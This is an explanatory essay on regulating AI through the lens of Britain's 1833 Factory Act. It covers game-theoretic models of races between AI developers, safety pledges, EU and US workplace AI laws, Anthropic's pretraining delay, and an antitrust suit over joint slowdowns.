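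According to *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980), the inspectors began enforcing the law only after a factory census in 1835. By the paper's figures, the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 over the next few years, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. The same figures imply that the total workforce grew by almost a fifth, so foreign rivals did not ruin the industry by undercutting it.

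The law was only one cause of the fall in child labour. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the work in cotton mills had already fallen significantly before 1833, as more adults gained factory experience. Mills were also switching from water power to steam, which needed fewer children. But Nardinelli estimated that children made up about 14% of workers in steam mills and 21% in water mills, so even a complete switch to steam would not have brought the share down to 7.9%. Some of the recorded fall may not have been real, because England did not register births until 1837 and a mill could easily pass off a child of twelve as thirteen.

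Limits on child labour cost water mills more because they relied more on children. Families who needed their children's wages also lost income. VoxEU describes mothers who reluctantly found jobs for their children because the father's wage was missing or too small. Laws could also backfire. An 1874 act raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875, so many started early.

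### A race between two developers

AI developers face a harder version of the mill owners' problem if whoever finishes first takes most of the market. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race between two teams. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, and teams that finish together share it. A cautious team completes one step per round and pays for safety work. A reckless team skips that expense and completes s steps per round, but has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything.

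If the prize is much larger than any income or costs along the way, a team's average payoff per round is roughly:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious team | B/2W | 0 |
| Reckless team | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

Suppose B/W is 100, reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Two cautious teams get 50 each, and two reckless teams get 30 each. But when a reckless team faces a cautious one, the reckless team gets 60 and the cautious team gets nothing. Each team does better by being reckless whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 50.

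Two cautious teams do better than two reckless ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. Han and colleagues assume that teams copy whoever is more successful, so caution spreads more easily than recklessness only if it does better against an even mix of cautious and reckless rivals. That requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, competition favours recklessness even though both teams would do better if both were cautious.

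When the risk is below 33%, the racers do best by being reckless, but that may still be bad for everyone else, because the calculation leaves out harm to bystanders. More teams make the problem worse, because a reckless team is then more likely to win. If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and at a 60% risk, caution does better than recklessness.

### Penalties and pledges

In the example, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does if a reckless team loses more than 30 on average to penalties. If the average loss is between 10 and 30, caution is better only against a cautious rival. A penalty of 60 therefore makes caution better against any rival if inspectors catch more than half of violations. If they catch fewer than one in six, recklessness is the better choice even against a cautious rival.

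The teams could also police each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), cautious teams can slow a reckless rival, for example by refusing to share knowledge with it, but doing so also slows them. If a cautious team slows both sides equally, by enough to stop the rival completely, caution beats recklessness throughout the range where competition would otherwise favour the wrong choice. Two cautious teams still finish, but when a cautious team meets a reckless one, neither does.

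A pledge can work with a smaller penalty. Suppose each team promises to be cautious only if the other promises too. A team that refuses will face a reckless rival and get 30, while one that signs and keeps its word gets 50. A team that signs and cheats gets 60 minus the penalty, so an average penalty of just over 10 is enough to deter cheating.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues simulated voluntary safety pledges between teams racing to develop AI in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). At moderately high risk, the most successful teams signed, kept their word, punished cheats and raced against anyone who refused to sign. Cheats survived when punishing them harmed the punisher as much as the cheat. Pledges also left teams free to take risks when the danger was low, whereas effective penalties on all risk-taking suppressed it even then.

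Trust alone may be enough to make teams cautious when the risk is near the top of the range. At a 70% risk, a team facing a cautious rival would get 45 by being reckless and 50 by being cautious. Even without a penalty, each team would therefore choose caution if it were sure the other would too.

### Rules for AI at work

According to Pannini and Benassi, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work) from December 2027. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, a right to human review of significant automated decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping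 new directive* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect of either law.

Human review would reduce AI's cost advantage without removing it. In the caption-writing experiment, human grading cost more than 500 times as much as AI grading. If people had rechecked a tenth of the AI's grades at the same cost per grade, the total would still have been only about a tenth of what human grading cost. Employers would therefore still have a strong reason to use AI, and some reason to make the review as quick as possible.

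Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that EU law still doesn't cover every algorithmic management tool used in conventional jobs. For instance, a system can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. They want a further law, the Quality Jobs Act, to fill the gaps. According to the union federation EFBWW, the European Commission had not yet published its proposal for the act when workers rallied in support of it in Brussels on 1 December.

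They also want unions to bargain over how employers design and introduce these systems. In the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the AI. Consulting them earlier need not make a firm less competitive. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved their jobs and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that this would usually happen, but if it did, competition would give employers a reason to consult workers even without a law.

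American states have concentrated on disclosure. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes three laws:

| State | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Notices of mass layoffs must say whether AI is a reason | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut | Similar disclosure in layoff notices, and employers must tell job applicants when they use AI | In force since October 2026 |
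| California | Employers must give notice if AI is responsible for mass layoffs, and the state must publish quarterly totals | Starts in July 2027 |

Only New York's law has been in force long enough to judge, and no employer there cited AI in a notice during its first year. Yet employers nationwide attributed more than 140,000 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Few of those cuts may have been in New York or large enough to require a notice. Employers may also describe the same cuts differently to investors and to a state labour department. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella says the checkbox will mean little without clear guidance on what counts.

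Even accurate disclosure wouldn't make it more expensive to replace workers with AI, unless customers or staff avoided the firms that did so. The main benefit of disclosure would be better evidence about which jobs AI is replacing.

### Developers that slow down

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls this a very substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

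The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the measure will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suspects the estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled these waits too. They found fairly small effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that developers spend on such research. The estimates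 use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2–4 weeks (Lifland), 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

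They are not independent either, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their proposal on the project's blog.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can reward caution. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company whose shares were already volatile.

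Many people at the leading developers doubt that a company can slow down much alone. In July 2026, some of them signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). An open letter from 1,224 employees asked the American government to help develop the tools to slow AI development jointly (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

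But slowing down together may be illegal. On 18 September, paying users of four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly backing a slowdown, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to a joint decision.

If the court agrees with the plaintiffs, developers could still choose caution, but they could not make the mutual promises that make caution worthwhile in Han and colleagues' model. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies needn't wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the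 problem because it wouldn't depend on an agreement between competitors. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for such a law.

### Whether activity would move elsewhere

Rules can push activity to places or industries they don't cover. Britain's 1833 Factory Act exempted silk mills from most of its limits, although the silk industry relied on children more than any other textile industry. Most trades outside textiles, apart from mining, had no comparable limits for decades, so children who lost mill jobs could look for work in those trades.

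How much AI activity would move to avoid a rule depends on what the rule applies to. A delivery company can't serve Brussels with riders in a country with weaker laws, but a bank could more easily move its call centre from Ireland to Britain, which has no AI-specific law. The EU's oversight requirements don't yet apply, so there is no evidence yet of firms moving to avoid them.

The objection is strongest for frontier AI. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up only part of that lead, but the year-long delay that Larsen and Dean estimate could use up all of it. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development and so will probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also supports cooperation with China on safety, but puts more weight on domestic law and keeping advanced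 chips from China.

### Who writes the rules

Companies that profit from AI already spend heavily on politics, and they may support rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel argued that this had happened with Britain's 1833 Factory Act. Owners of large steam mills could comply more cheaply than owners of water mills, which relied more on children and needed long hours to make up for time lost when the water was low.

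Safety rules could favour large AI developers in the same way. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford audits and risk assessments that might put a start-up out of business. President Trump has questioned why the industry's leaders would ask for regulation. Companies can also lobby to weaken or delay rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later delayed parts of the Act, which gave them much of what they wanted, although the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

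A rule can still work when some of its supporters profit from it. The steam-mill owners Marvel describes may have supported the Factory Act to hurt their rivals, but far fewer children worked in textile mills once inspectors enforced it. Those inspectors answered to the government, and owners could not send them away. Anthropic, by contrast, has voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to do the same.
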